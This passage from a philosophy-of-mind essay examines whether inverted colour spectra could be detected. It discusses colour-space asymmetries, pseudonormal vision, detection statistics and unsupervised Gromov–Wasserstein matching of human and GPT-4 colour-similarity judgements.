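Reversing the red–green axis turns the warm group into green and yellow, and reversing the blue–yellow and black–white axes together turns it into red and blue, so neither preserves the grouping. Reversing all three axes does preserve it, because warm colours become cool, cool colours become warm, and white, which is grouped with the warm colours, becomes black, which is grouped with the cool ones. An argument against this inversion must therefore rely on the difference between looking warm and looking cool,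 not just on which colours go together.

Byrne suggests, citing Hardin, that this difference may not come from learned associations with temperature. Neil Campbell went further in a 2000 paper, summarised in Simon Fraser University's bibliography *The Inverted Spectrum*, arguing that colour qualities are partly made up of feelings, so that inverting the qualities would also invert the feelings, and that this would probably show in behaviour. His argument would count against all three inversions, since each gives at least one warm colour a cool look. But a person who learned as a child that red taps run hot and fires glow orange might easily come to call those colours warm, however they looked. Evidence from infants, or from people with very different surroundings, would be more persuasive than adults' descriptions.

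Black and white also differ in their connections with light. According to the same Simon Fraser University bibliography, a 2007 paper by Justin Broackes argued that black and white cannot be exchanged because of their links to illumination, shadow and visibility. If he is right about this, both inversions that exchange black and white fail, but red–green reversal is unaffected. Broackes's own conclusion was broader because, on the bibliography's reading, he also thought that exchanging red and green requires exchanging black and white, a claim that Palmer's solid does not support.

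His asymmetry helps to detect an inversion, but it doesn't obviously help structural individuation. Darkness hides things because of how black relates to lighting, and that relation, like warmth, is not among those Clark and Rosenthal use to define a quality.

### Do unmixed hues exist?

The argument has often relied on unique hues, which look unmixed. The concept comes from Ewald Hering's opponent-colours theory, which arranges colours by how reddish or greenish, how bluish or yellowish, and how blackish or whitish they look. The theory also links these appearances to three opposed processes in the brain.

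Physiological evidence counts against the first part of the theory. Cells early in the visual pathway do compare signals from different types of cone, but, as *Multiplicative modulations enhance diversity of hue-selective cells* explains, they compare long- with medium-wavelength cones and short-wavelength cones with the other two. These axes don't match Hering's red–green and blue–yellow pairs. The psychological part is also disputed. *Representation of Perceptual Color Space in Macaque Posterior Inferior Temporal Cortex* reviews evidence that unique hues are no more salient than other hues, and that their positions vary between people and between language groups. It raises the possibility that unique hues matter because people learn to treat them as important.

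Some vision scientists now reject both parts of the theory. They propose that the cone comparisons encode light efficiently while keeping fine spatial detail, and that the brain later produces colour categories, which are shaped by what people need colour for.

Defenders also have some evidence. Forder, Bosten and colleagues (2017), in *A neural signature of the unique hues*, recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people looked at unique hues and at the hues between them. One component of the response, about 230 milliseconds after the colour appeared, peaked earlier for the unique hues. *Cone Photoreceptor Sensitivities and Unique Hue Chromatic Responses* argues that unique hues have a physiological basis in the responses of the cones. The recordings show a real difference between the two groups of hues, but they don't show that it is innate. Forder and colleagues place the effect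 after perceptual processing and leave open how much language and environment contribute to it.

The three inversions all map unique hues to unique hues, so giving up unique hues would still leave each of them facing the other asymmetries. Helmholtz's measurements of saturation and the differences in lightness don't depend on anyone judging whether a hue looks unmixed. The step counts are more vulnerable, because counting the hues between blue and red requires saying where blue and red are. Without unique hues, those endpoints become a matter of convention or of which examples people prefer.

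Hardin's reply to the inversion argument depends on some hues being unmixed. In *Philosophy and Color* (1998), he considers the objection that a complete account of the brain processes behind seeing red might fit an experience of green equally well. He replies by changing the example to red and orange. Orange looks like a mixture and red doesn't, so an adequate account of seeing orange should describe a process with two components, and it would not fit the experience of red equally well. This contrast disappears if no hue is really unmixed. Even if some are, it doesn't distinguish red from green, since both would count as unmixed, and Hardin admits that the challenge of inversion "has not been fully met".

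Some researchers have proposed, based on the ways people differ over particular hues, that the brain represents hues as separate categories rather than as positions in a space with a few dimensions. If they are right, there may be no red–green or blue–yellow axis to reverse. A defender of inversion could still propose exchanging red with green, but would have to say which relations among the categories the exchange must preserve.

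## Approximate symmetry and differences between people

Human colour space almost certainly has no exact symmetry, but an inverted person might still go unnoticed. Byrne points out in his notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that red–green reversal could be detectable in principle even if we had no way of knowing whether it ever occurs. Whether we could know depends on how much the inversion changes the relations among colours, compared with how much one person's judgements vary between trials and how much people with ordinary vision differ.

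### How far a mapping distorts a colour space

The distortion of a mapping f is the largest change it makes in the distance between any two colours. If d(x, y) is the distance between colours x and y, the distortion is the largest value of |d(f(x), f(y)) − d(x, y)| over all pairs. An automorphism has a distortion of zero.

In the simplified colour solid, the most saturated red and green each lie 1 from middle grey. Suppose we make the green slightly duller, so that it lies 0.9 from grey. Red–green reversal, which exchanges these two colours and leaves yellow, blue, black, white and grey fixed, then changes the distance between red and grey from 1 to 0.9. The other distances among these seven colours change by less (red to yellow, for example, goes from 1.50 to 1.44), so the distortion is 0.1. Locke's half-turn also exchanges yellow with blue, which changes the distance between yellow and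 white from 1.12 to 1.80 and gives a distortion of 0.68 on the same seven colours. Neither mapping is an automorphism, but red–green reversal is much closer to being one.

To judge that one colour is more like a second than like a third is to compare two distances. If a mapping has distortion ε, each distance changes by at most ε, so the difference between them changes by at most 2ε. With a distortion of 0.1, an inversion can reverse a comparison only if the two distances were within 0.2 of each other. Invert will still say that red is more like orange than like green. He will disagree with other people only when the two distances are nearly equal, which is also when their own judgements are least consistent.

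### Noise and the number of trials

Suppose an experimenter repeatedly shows someone a red card, a green card and a grey one, and asks whether the red or the green is more like the grey. The asymmetry is so slight that the person picks green on 55% of trials. To show that this isn't guessing, the experimenter has to tell a rate of 55% from one of 50%. With a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of trials needed is

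n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. At five seconds each, the trials take a little over an hour. If the rate were 52.5%, it would take about 3,100 trials, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

Rosenthal builds a quality space from just noticeable differences, which experimenters measure using similar statistics. As Rosenthal explains, they count two stimuli as discriminable when a participant reports a difference on a chosen percentage of trials, sometimes 50% and sometimes more.

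Noise of this kind can hide an inversion when there are too few trials, but enough trials will reveal any departure from 50% if the person's underlying rate stays the same. It is harder to know what rate to expect from someone who is not inverted.

### Hiding inside the normal range

Suppose the experimenter measures how much farther red lies from grey than green does, with enough trials that noise no longer matters. Among people with ordinary vision, scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10. An inverted man with an otherwise average colour space will score −0.10, because red samples look to him the way green samples look to other people. About 2.3% of ordinary people score that low or lower. The experimenter therefore can't tell from the score whether he is inverted or at the low end of the ordinary range, and more trials would only measure the same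 score more precisely. If the standard deviation were 0.02, his score would be ten standard deviations below the mean, far outside the ordinary range.

These figures are invented, but ordinary colour vision does vary a lot between people. Leo Hurvich and colleagues published the best-known measurement, which Clark relied on, in 1968. They found a 30-nanometre spread in the wavelength of light that looks pure green. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes such differences partly to the lens of the eye and the pigments of the cones. Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths may also match exactly for one person and look plainly different to another.

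The retina varies even more. In *Unsupervised Learning of Cone Spectral Classes from Natural Images*, Benson, Manning and Brainard (2014) report that the ratio of long-wavelength (L) to medium-wavelength (M) cones ranges from about 1:3 to 16:1. Someone at the upper end can still pass the standard tests of colour vision.

This variation mostly concerns which stimuli produce which qualities, and people could differ in this even if the relations between their qualities were exactly the same. It still makes an inverted person harder to find, because experimenters have to use stimuli. A card that looks an unmixed green to one person looks slightly bluish to another, so their measured distances from grey will differ even if their colour spaces are identical. An experimenter can remove some of this variation by first letting each participant choose the red and green that look most unmixed. People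 will still differ in how vivid those colours look and in how finely they discriminate between them.

### Shifted spectra

Some philosophers use these ordinary differences instead of the inverted spectrum. Block (1999), in *Jack and Jill have shifted spectra*, argues that people of different sex, race or age probably have colour experiences that are slightly shifted relative to one another. When men mix red and green light to match an orange, women tend to find the result too red or too green. The amount of pigment in front of the light-sensitive cells also varies with age and skin colour. Block chose these groups so that nobody would be tempted to call one normal and another defective.

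Byrne illustrates a shift with a row of green patches that runs from yellowish to bluish. Smith's experience of the third patch may have the same quality as Jones's experience of the fourth, and his experience of the fourth may match hers of the fifth. Smith's qualities come in the same order as Jones's but are produced by slightly different stimuli, whereas in an inversion red and green change places.

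Shifted spectra actually occur, so an argument based on them doesn't rely on a controversial claim about what is possible. Block uses them to argue against the view that the quality of a colour experience depends only on which colour it represents an object as having. If Jack and Jill both see a chip correctly, but it looks pure green to one and slightly bluish to the other, their experiences represent the same colour with different qualities. One reply is that at most one of them sees the exact shade correctly, although both are right that the chip is green.

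Shifted spectra do very little to undermine structural individuation. They are detectable, since Smith and Jones will choose different patches as the purest green. Each quality also keeps its place among the others while its causes change, and Clark regards this kind of case as harmless.

### Pseudonormal vision

People might also differ much more, if anyone has the swapped L and M pigments that Nida-Rümelin's argument predicts. Vision scientists call this condition pseudonormal vision. In *Pseudonormal vision* (1996), Nida-Rümelin cites a 1974 estimate by Thomas Piantanida that about 14 in every 10,000 men have it. The estimate covers men because the relevant genes are on the X chromosome, and men have only one copy of it.

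Ross (1999) explains the physiology behind the argument in *Color Science and Spectrum Inversion*. A cone's output varies with the logarithm of the light it absorbs. The visual system's red–green channel encodes red when the L output minus the M output is positive, and green when it is negative. As an idealised example, suppose the L pigment absorbs twice as much of the light from a tomato as the M pigment does. In base-2 logarithms, the difference is log 2 = 1, so the tomato looks red. If the pigments are swapped but the wiring is not, the difference is log ½ = −1, and the tomato looks green. The swap does not affect yellow and blue.

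This calculation treats the difference between L and M cones as the red–green axis of experience, although the two don't match exactly. Reversing the cone difference might therefore turn some unmixed hues into mixed ones, and the person might pick unusual samples as unmixed.

Nida-Rümelin holds that no philosophical theory should imply that a hypothesis colour scientists take seriously is incoherent, unstatable or false. She therefore objects to theories that rule out a red–green reversal with no effect on ordinary behaviour, even if it turns out that nobody has the condition.

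Ross thinks the principle is too strong, because scientists' hypotheses can contain philosophical assumptions. Swapped pigments reverse the signals, but they reverse the experience only if experience depends solely on the perceiver's internal states. If it also depends on the physical properties of the objects seen, as some philosophers hold, a positive signal could encode red in one person and a negative signal could encode red in another. Nida-Rümelin objects that the brain has no access to what caused its state, so it would be mysterious how identical brain states could encode different colours. Ross thinks this objection assumes the point at issue. In a follow-up, Ross reports her reply that an opponent must offer an alternative empirical theory, and answers that the same theory of colour vision fits both philosophical views.

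### Whether the wiring follows the pigment

A simpler objection applies even if experience depends only on the brain. The sign reversal occurs only if the nervous system treats certain cones as L cones regardless of the pigment they contain, but a developing brain might instead learn which cones are which from their signals.

The genetic evidence gives little reason to expect cones to have fixed labels independent of their pigment. Nathans, Hogness and Piantanida describe the genes for the red and green pigments (those of the L and M cones) as 98% identical, and propose that they lie one after another on the chromosome. Piantanida made the estimate of one man in 700 before researchers had isolated these genes. According to Benson and colleagues, the only known difference between L and M cones is their pigment, so it is unclear what would make something an L cone containing M pigment rather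 than an M cone. An undiscovered marker could distinguish the two, and Nida-Rümelin's argument seems to need one.

The retina's wiring does not appear to depend on such a marker. *Neural circuits in the mouse retina support color vision* describes red–green opponency in primates as arising from a circuit that does not select cones by type. Small ganglion cells, which carry signals out of the eye, each receive input from one or very few L and M cones, and this small number produces the contrast between the two types. Later stages of the visual system must still separate the signals by cone type.

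Benson and colleagues showed that cone signals contain enough information to sort the cones by type. They simulated a patch of 400 cones, with equal numbers of L and M cones and 6% short-wavelength (S) cones, and recorded its responses to two million pieces of natural images. Nearby cones had more similar responses than distant ones, and at any given distance, cones of the same type had more similar responses than cones of different types. An algorithm turned these correlations into distances and used multidimensional scaling to arrange the cones in a three-dimensional space. The three types formed separate groups, and the algorithm classified every L and M cone correctly. It did worse when one type greatly outnumbered the other or when their pigments were more alike.

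After separating the L and M cones into two groups, the algorithm must still identify which group is which. It does this by comparing them with the S cones, which are easy to identify. M cones are closer to S cones in sensitivity than L cones are, and this asymmetry prevents the L and M labels from being exchanged. A brain that used the same information would assign the labels correctly even if the pigments had been swapped.

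*A Computational Framework for Modeling Emergence of Color Vision* (2024) describes a simulated cortex that received only signals from the optic nerve. The model learned by predicting how these signals fluctuated as the eye made tiny movements, and it developed colour vision without any information about what kinds of cones the eye contained. The simulation shows that such learning is possible and makes it a little more plausible that the brain learns this way, but it doesn't show that the brain does.

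Experiments on living eyes are harder to interpret. *The spectral identity of foveal cones is preserved in hue perception* reports what people saw when researchers stimulated single cones. White was the most common response overall. When people did report a hue, it was most often red or yellow for L cones and green or blue for M cones, but cones with the same pigment often produced different colours. This counts against the simple idea that each L cone has its own connection to the brain that always produces a sensation of red. But it doesn't show whether the usual link between L cones and reddish colours is learned or built in.

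Gene therapy comes closer to testing the flexibility of the later stages. According to *Plasticity in perception*, researchers injected the gene for a missing L pigment into the eyes of adult colour-blind monkeys, which then began to discriminate colours as animals with three types of cone do. So even an adult visual system can use signals from a pigment it never had. It is unclear whether the new signals used existing pathways or caused the system to recalibrate, and nobody knows how they changed the monkeys' experience. The same review describes people who spent a few days wearing glasses that exaggerated red–green contrasts and then reported stronger contrasts even without the glasses. This suggests that colour appearance is adjustable, though strengthening contrasts is a much smaller change than reversing them.

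Overall, the evidence makes it more likely that people with swapped pigments see red and green as everyone else does. Byrne also thinks actual cases of inversion are unlikely. The failure to find a case adds little evidence, since we should expect to find none whether people with swapped pigments are inverted but hard to detect or not inverted at all.

With the invented scores, an inverted man would be hard to detect from one asymmetry alone. Suppose 14 men in 10,000 are inverted, and that their scores vary around −0.10 as much as other men's vary around 0.10. A score of −0.10 is then about seven times as likely from an inverted man as from an ordinary one. But ordinary men are so much more common that a man with this score has only about a 1% chance of being inverted. If five asymmetries varied independently, and a man had the typical inverted score on each, the chance would rise to about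 97%. So an inverted person who is within the normal range on every measure may still be detectable from the combination of scores, unless that combination is also common among ordinary people.

### Small changes in relations and large changes in quality

Defenders of structural individuation can accept that people differ. Rosenthal says that no two people discriminate stimuli in exactly the same way, and that even one person's abilities change over time. He therefore expects people's repertoires of qualities to vary slightly too, and thinks this is the right result. This seems right for everyday variation. If one person's greens are slightly less distinct from each other than someone else's, it is natural to suppose that the greens themselves differ slightly.

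A large swap with a small distortion is more difficult. Let Nonvert have the colour space with the slightly dull green, so that tomatoes produce a quality 1 from grey and grass produces one 0.9 from grey. Invert has the same qualities but with red and green exchanged, so for him tomatoes are at 0.9 and grass is at 1. If we compare the two men stimulus by stimulus, no distance among the seven colours differs by more than 0.1. Two plausible principles then give different answers about how tomatoes look to Invert:

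- If qualities in the same position are the same, tomatoes look green to him, because his tomato quality has exactly the position of Nonvert's green.
- If small differences in relations make only small differences in quality, tomatoes look almost red to him, because his relations among the stimuli are almost the same as Nonvert's.

Red and green are 1.9 apart in this space, so the two answers can't both be right.

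We can also imagine a series of people between Nonvert and Invert, for whom tomatoes lie 0.99, 0.98 and so on from grey, while grass lies 0.91, 0.92 and so on from it. If the look of tomatoes changed gradually along the series from red to green, someone in the middle would see them as an intermediate colour, perhaps yellow or grey. But in that person's colour space, tomatoes are still far from both yellow and grey. So the look of tomatoes must jump from red to green somewhere, even though the relations change by only a hundredth or two at each step. A defender can accept the jump, but it is hard to see why such a slight change in how vivid grass looks should so greatly change how tomatoes look.

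We can save the second principle by applying it to repertoires. Nonvert and Invert have exactly the same repertoire, and the people between them have slightly different ones. We would then compare two people by matching their qualities in whichever way least distorts the relations among those qualities, not by stimulus. This fits what Rosenthal says, and it allows Invert to be fully inverted. But it gives up the idea that people who respond almost alike to every stimulus must have almost the same experience of it. It also leaves two equally good ways to match the person in the middle of the series with Nonvert, one on which tomatoes look red to that person and one on which they look green.

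Rosenthal's use of a threshold creates a further difficulty. If two stimuli count as discriminable when someone tells them apart on at least 75% of trials, then rates of 78% and 80% count as the same. An inversion that changed many rates without moving any across the threshold would preserve every relation in the structure, and so be an exact automorphism. Such an inversion is unlikely in a real colour space, because some pairs will lie very close to the threshold. Still, a defender who relies on slight asymmetries has a reason to include the exact rates in the structure, and would then have to explain why a difference of two percentage points is part of what makes red the colour it is.

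Rosenthal has another possible answer, because he also describes the quality of red as the one that enables people to pick out physically red things. On this description, the quality that tomatoes produce in Invert is red because it helps him pick out red things, so there is no inversion. But this answer identifies the quality by its relation to stimuli rather than by its position among other qualities. Shifted spectra also show that this relation can't determine the exact shade. Smith and Jones can both pick out the fourth patch in the row even though it looks bluer to one of them.

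## Comparing colour spaces without labels

A computer can match two people's colours without information about which stimulus produced which experience, by finding the match that least distorts the relations among the colours. Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Masafumi Oizumi and their colleagues have made this an experimental method. They collect similarity judgements from two groups of people, remove the colour names, and have an algorithm match the colours from the distances alone. They then restore the names to check whether the algorithm matched red with red. The same procedure can search for near-symmetries, because a near-symmetry is a way of matching a colour space to itself that hardly changes the distances.

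### Why the labels matter

Researchers usually compare two people's similarity judgements by matching the colours by label. They correlate one person's distances for every pair of colours with the other person's distances for the same pairs. This assumes that one person's experience of a red card corresponds to the other's, so it is badly suited to finding inversions.

Suppose Nonvert and Invert both have the colour space with the slightly dull green, but with red and green exchanged for Invert. When seven colours are compared with their labels on, no distance between two colours differs by more than 0.1 from one person to the other, and an experimenter could easily attribute that to noise. Without the labels, the two spaces match perfectly. Restoring the labels reveals the inversion, because the match pairs Nonvert's red card with Invert's green card and vice versa.

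This works only because the space is asymmetrical. If green were as vivid as red, the crossed and uncrossed matches would fit the distances equally well.

### How the matching works

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, use a technique called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. It has five steps.

1. Make a distance matrix for each group. If there are n colours, D(i, j) is the distance between colours i and j for the first group, and D′(k, l) is the distance between colours k and l for the second.
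2. Allow soft matches. Γ(i, k) is the share of colour i in the first group that goes to colour k in the second. Every colour has a total share of 1/n to give or receive, and it can divide this among several partners.
3. Give each matching Γ a cost, summed over all i, j, k and l:

   cost(Γ) = Σ [D(i, j) − D′(k, l)]² Γ(i, k) Γ(j, l)

The bracket compares a distance in the first group with a distance in the second. It counts only to the extent that i goes to k and j goes to l, so the sum is small when close pairs go to close pairs and distant pairs to distant ones.
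4. The algorithm searches for a matching with a small sum. Ninety-three colours have about 10¹⁴⁴ one-to-one matchings, far too many to try, so it starts with a random Γ and improves it until no small change helps. To make the search easier, it subtracts λH(Γ) from the sum, where H(Γ) is the entropy of the matching (higher when the shares are more spread out) and λ sets how much this counts. Kawakita and colleagues ran the search 200 times for each comparison, varying λ and the starting point.
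5. They kept the matching with the smallest sum, calculated without the entropy term. They then restored the labels and counted the colours whose largest share went to the same colour in the other group. The matching rate is the percentage of colours for which this was true.

### Matching a space to itself

Suppose both matrices come from the same group, so that D′ = D. Matching every colour to itself costs nothing. Now take some other one-to-one matching, which sends each colour i to σ(i). All of i's share goes to σ(i), so the cost becomes

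(1/n²) Σ [D(i, j) − D(σ(i), σ(j))]²

summed over all i and j. No term in this sum can be negative, so the total is zero only if D(i, j) = D(σ(i), σ(j)) for every pair of colours. A matching that meets this condition is an automorphism.

Soft matches add no zero-cost solutions, as long as different colours are always some distance apart. If colour i is split between k and l, the sum includes a term that compares i's distance from itself, which is zero, with the distance between k and l, which isn't. Every zero-cost solution other than the identity is therefore a non-trivial automorphism.

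The cost of a one-to-one matching is the average squared change in distance, so a low-cost matching is an approximate symmetry. Distortion depends on the largest change, but cost is an average, so a low-cost matching can still change a few distances greatly. For the seven colours in the space with the dull green, red–green reversal has a cost of 0.0023 and Locke's half-turn has a cost of 0.079, about 35 times as much.

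Two real groups never give identical matrices. Because of noise, even the correct matching leaves some mismatch between them, and an inversion leaves slightly more on average. If the difference is small compared with the effects of noise, the inversion will sometimes fit better. But the mismatch is summed over thousands of pairs of colours, so much of the noise cancels, and the correct matching can fit better even if the asymmetry is smaller than the error in a typical distance.

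### Typical and atypical colour vision

Kawakita and colleagues asked people online to rate how different pairs of 93 colours looked, on an eight-point scale, after seeing each pair for a quarter of a second. They analysed the answers of 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who reported being colour blind and whose screening test results were consistent with red–green colour blindness. Counting each colour paired with itself, there are 4,371 pairs, and nobody rated more than 162 of them. The researchers therefore pooled the answers of 128 people at a time, fitted points to each group's ratings, and used the distances between the points. They repeated each comparison with 20 random pairs of groups. The table shows the average percentage of colours whose correct partner was the most likely match, or among the three or five most likely.

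| Groups compared | Likeliest | Likeliest three | Likeliest five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Atypical with atypical | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with atypical | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The matching rate was 51%, but the samples include many similar shades, and the correct shade was among the five most likely matches 94% of the time on average. That average could hardly have been so high if red–green reversal had been the best match in more than one or two of the 20 comparisons, because it would have moved every colour except the greys and the pure yellows and blues. In the comparison that the researchers plot in detail, the matchings that fitted better also tended to be more accurate, as one would expect if no inversion fitted nearly as well as the correct match.

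The 20 comparisons are not independent, however. Two groups of 128 include all but one of the 257 atypical participants, so those comparisons mostly regroup the same people.

The failure to match typical with atypical groups is more surprising, because their distances had a correlation of 0.66. In the atypical groups' space, reds and greens lie close together. This local difference seems to have been enough to make a wrong matching fit better overall than the right one. The result fits the claim of Fink and colleagues that colour-blind people see every colour differently, but it is weak evidence for it. The algorithm matches all 93 colours together, so a change among the reds and greens can also spoil the matches for blues and yellows whose own relations have hardly changed.

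### Language models

The group had already applied the method to language models. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2024), Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate the same 93 colours. The prompts identified each colour by its hex code, a six-character code for amounts of red, green and blue light. For comparison, the researchers calculated distances between the colours in two standard colour spaces, RGB and LAB. RGB uses those three amounts directly, while colour scientists designed LAB to approximate perceived differences.

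| Matched with people with typical vision | Correlation | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with atypical vision | 0.57 | 7.5% |

A matching rate depends on noise in the ratings as well as on the structures being compared, so these rates don't show that GPT-4 resembles people more closely than people resemble one another. The human matrix in this study averaged the ratings of all 426 people with typical vision, whereas each group of 128 in the later study supplied only about two ratings per pair of colours. Noise doesn't explain the poor match between typical and atypical vision, though, since the rate was still only 7.5% with everyone's ratings included.

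LAB correlates with people's judgements almost as well as GPT-4 does, but it matches them at close to the chance rate. This may be partly because the correlation used here depends only on the order of the distances, while the matching depends on their sizes. If large colour differences look smaller than the sum of the small steps along the way, as Bujack and colleagues reported, a formula designed for small differences could put distances roughly in the right order but get many of their sizes wrong. A failed match between two people therefore doesn't show that they order similarities differently, since they may only use the rating scale differently.

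GPT-4 learned from human-written text and perhaps images, and the prompt mentioned people describing colours by their hex codes. Its success suggests that such data contain enough information to reconstruct the asymmetries of colour space quite finely, but not that text alone is enough. GPT-3.5, which learned only from text, matched people far less well. Kawakita and colleagues caution that the model and the participants probably shared a language and culture, which may have improved the match. GPT-4 also did well, though slightly less so, when it was given colour patches instead of hex codes.

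Systems that agree on how similar colours are may still differ in other uses of colour. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) tested vision-language models, which process images and text, by asking them to choose colours for words. The models approximated broad colour categories but missed finer points of human agreement, and for some words, including "apple", they defaulted to one blue.

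### Children

If people's similarity judgements came mostly from learning colour words, young children's judgements should differ a good deal from adults'. Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues tested this with Japanese children aged 3 to 12, Chinese children aged 6 to 8, and Japanese adults, using nine colours and a four-point scale. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) describes the experiment, which used a touch panel simple enough for some three-year-olds. All the groups gave similar judgements, although children's use of colour names changes considerably between the ages of 3 and 12. Judgements of certain pairs of colours did change slightly with age.

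Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, argue that these changes could be noise. They simulated children by taking adults' answers and adding errors, including random responses on 20% of trials for three-year-olds and 5% for twelve-year-olds. The simulated children showed the same apparent changes with age. On a short scale, errors push the average away from the ends, because an answer already at the bottom can only move up. So if adults rate a pair of colours as very similar, careless answers will make it look as if children find the pair less similar.

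This criticism doesn't weaken the resemblance between children and adults, and if anything makes it closer. The resemblance suggests that learning colour words does not produce the main relations among colours. But the analysis that Bosten and Franklin reproduce uses the colour labels to correlate each child's ratings with the adult average, so a child with a near-symmetrical inversion would score almost as well as any other. A computer could compare the ratings without labels by checking every one-to-one matching of the nine colours, since there are only 362,880. It is less clear whether 36 distances on a four-point scale are precise enough to distinguish red–green reversal from the correct match.

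### What a good match shows

When the search matches two groups' colours correctly, no inversion it reached fits their judgements as well. This is evidence that the structure has no symmetry at the resolution of the experiment. An inversion might still fit almost as well, and the experiment could miss a shift smaller than the gaps between the colour samples. To find out how closely a red–green reversal fits, an experimenter could match one group to itself with red and green reversed, then compare the mismatch with that from correctly matching two groups of the same kind.

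A match doesn't show that the matched colours have the same quality. Kawakita and colleagues treat it as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. They use GPT-4 as a cautionary example, since they don't infer from its match that it is conscious. The philosopher Keith Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, likewise objects to press coverage that presented the human results as strong evidence that people have the same colour experiences.

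GPT-4 is a good counterexample to the idea that matching structure proves experience, but not to structural individuation, which can leave open which systems have qualities at all. Someone who accepts structural individuation will say that two people see colours alike if both have colour experience and their complete structures match in only one way. Someone who rejects it can say that the two people's qualities differ even though they stand in the same relations. Both expect the same matching rates, so the experiment cannot show which of them is right.

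Tsuchiya finds mathematical support for the relational view in the Yoneda lemma, a theorem of category theory, which studies objects through the mappings between them. Tsuchiya (2025) summarises the lemma as the principle that two things are the same if their relations are the same. But the lemma compares two objects by their relations to the same other objects, which somebody must identify first. In a comparison without labels, nobody has yet matched any of one person's colours with any of another's.

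Bosten and Franklin worry instead that similarity ratings might not measure qualities at all. Models of early colour signals account well for these ratings, and differences at any level of the visual system could affect them. If the ratings depend mainly on signals that come before the stage that determines how red and green look, a person whose inversion happened after those signals could give ordinary answers.

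### Averages, samples and local minima

So far, studies without labels have compared groups. The 2026 paper *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* credits such work with showing that colour space is largely the same across subjects, and cites Kawakita and colleagues as having detected individual variations. That goes beyond their data. Oizumi, a member of the team, said in a University of Tokyo press release that they could not say anything about individual differences.

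Averaging could hide many inverted people. Let d(x, y) be the distance between two colours for an ordinary perceiver, and let f be red–green reversal. If a fraction p of each group is inverted, the average distance is (1 − p) d(x, y) + p d(f(x), f(y)). Swapping reds and greens changes this average 1 − 2p times as much as it changes an ordinary person's distances. With one person in ten inverted, 80% of the asymmetry remains, and the algorithm would probably still match red with red. With half of them inverted, the average would be symmetrical even though no individual's colour space was. At Piantanida's estimate of 14 inverted men in 10,000, a group of 128 men would have less than a one-in-five chance of including one.

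The choice of colours can cause the opposite problem, an apparent asymmetry that isn't in colour space. Suppose red–green reversal were an exact symmetry, but the experimenter used 20 reddish samples and 10 greenish ones. The algorithm can only match samples with samples, so half of the reds would have no green counterpart, and the reversal would seem to fit poorly. An experimenter could avoid this by choosing samples in pairs, a red and a green of the same lightness and equally far from grey, and then checking whether the reversal still fits poorly.

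The search may also miss the best matching. Kawakita and colleagues acknowledge that it can stop at a local minimum, a matching that no small change improves even though a very different one would fit better. More random starts reduce this risk but never remove it. An experimenter can check a particular inversion more directly by starting the search there and comparing the final fit with that of the correct matching. A similar comparison can diagnose a failed match. If the correct matching fits better than the one the algorithm returned, the search failed; otherwise the two structures fit better some other way.

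Comparing individuals would avoid the averaging but require many more judgements from each person. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that they would need over 4,000 trials per participant, which would take about eight hours at the pace of their online experiment. In October 2025, Tsuchiya listed a study of individuals among the group's ongoing and future projects.

Oizumi, Lim and Kanai (2026), in *Principal bundle geometry of qualia*, have since proposed comparing individuals in two stages. They treat hue as a circle that people with similar eyes should share, and expect other parts of a person's quality space to depend more on learning. The first stage would check whether two people's hues have the same overall shape, and could then use Gromov–Wasserstein matching to compare them in finer detail. Detecting an inversion requires this detail, because two people could both have a circle of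 hues while one had red where the other had green. Only unequal distances around the circle, or between it and the other colours, could reveal the difference.

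## Positions that a structure cannot tell apart

Suppose a colour space had an exact red–green symmetry. Matching it to itself by distances alone would then give two perfect matches, one pairing red with red and the other pairing red with green. Are red and green then a single position, or do they differ in a way that relations fail to capture? Philosophers of mathematics and physics have debated the same problem in other structures, but their answers apply only partly to colours.

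The smallest example has two qualities, a and b, at a distance of 1 from each other. Swapping them preserves every distance. Each is at a distance of 0 from itself and 1 from something else, and any description that doesn't use the names "a" and "b" fits both or neither. There must still be two qualities, because a space with only one point contains no distance of 1.

### Kleiner's criterion

Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, offers a formal test of structuralism, his name for the claim that relations fix qualities. Structuralists about a domain, or set of elements, hold that relations alone single out each element, so no two elements can share a location. If no two do, every reshuffling that moves an element disturbs some relation, and the converse also holds. Kleiner concludes that structuralism about a domain is true if and only if the domain's only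 automorphism (a reshuffling that preserves every relation) is the trivial one, which leaves every element in place. By this test, structuralism is false of the two-point space.

Conversely, if two elements of a finite structure satisfy all the same descriptions, some automorphism carries one to the other, as Caulton and Butterfield (2011) prove in *On Kinds of Indiscernibility in Logic and Metaphysics*. In an infinite structure, two elements can satisfy all the same descriptions without any such automorphism. A colour space made up of distinguishable shades is finite, so this exception shouldn't matter here.

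Kleiner distinguishes structuralist approaches from merely structural ones. A researcher who maps people's colour similarities can use that structure to describe experience without being committed to any claim about what makes red red. Most of the spaces that mathematicians and physicists use have non-trivial automorphisms. A flat plane, for instance, has infinitely many, since any shift or rotation preserves all its distances. Even a collection of qualities with no relations counts as a structure, and every reshuffling of it is an automorphism. So someone who discovered a symmetry in human colour space could go on using the space as before, and only a structuralist would have to account for the symmetry.

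### What two people can refer to

An automorphism also limits what people can tell each other about their experiences. Kleiner (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, imagines that people choose labels for their own qualities. They can compare relations between qualities, such as which of two pairs is more alike, but have no reasonable way to check whether one person's quality is the same as another's. The labels therefore only have to preserve these relations, and any automorphism turns one acceptable set of labels into another.

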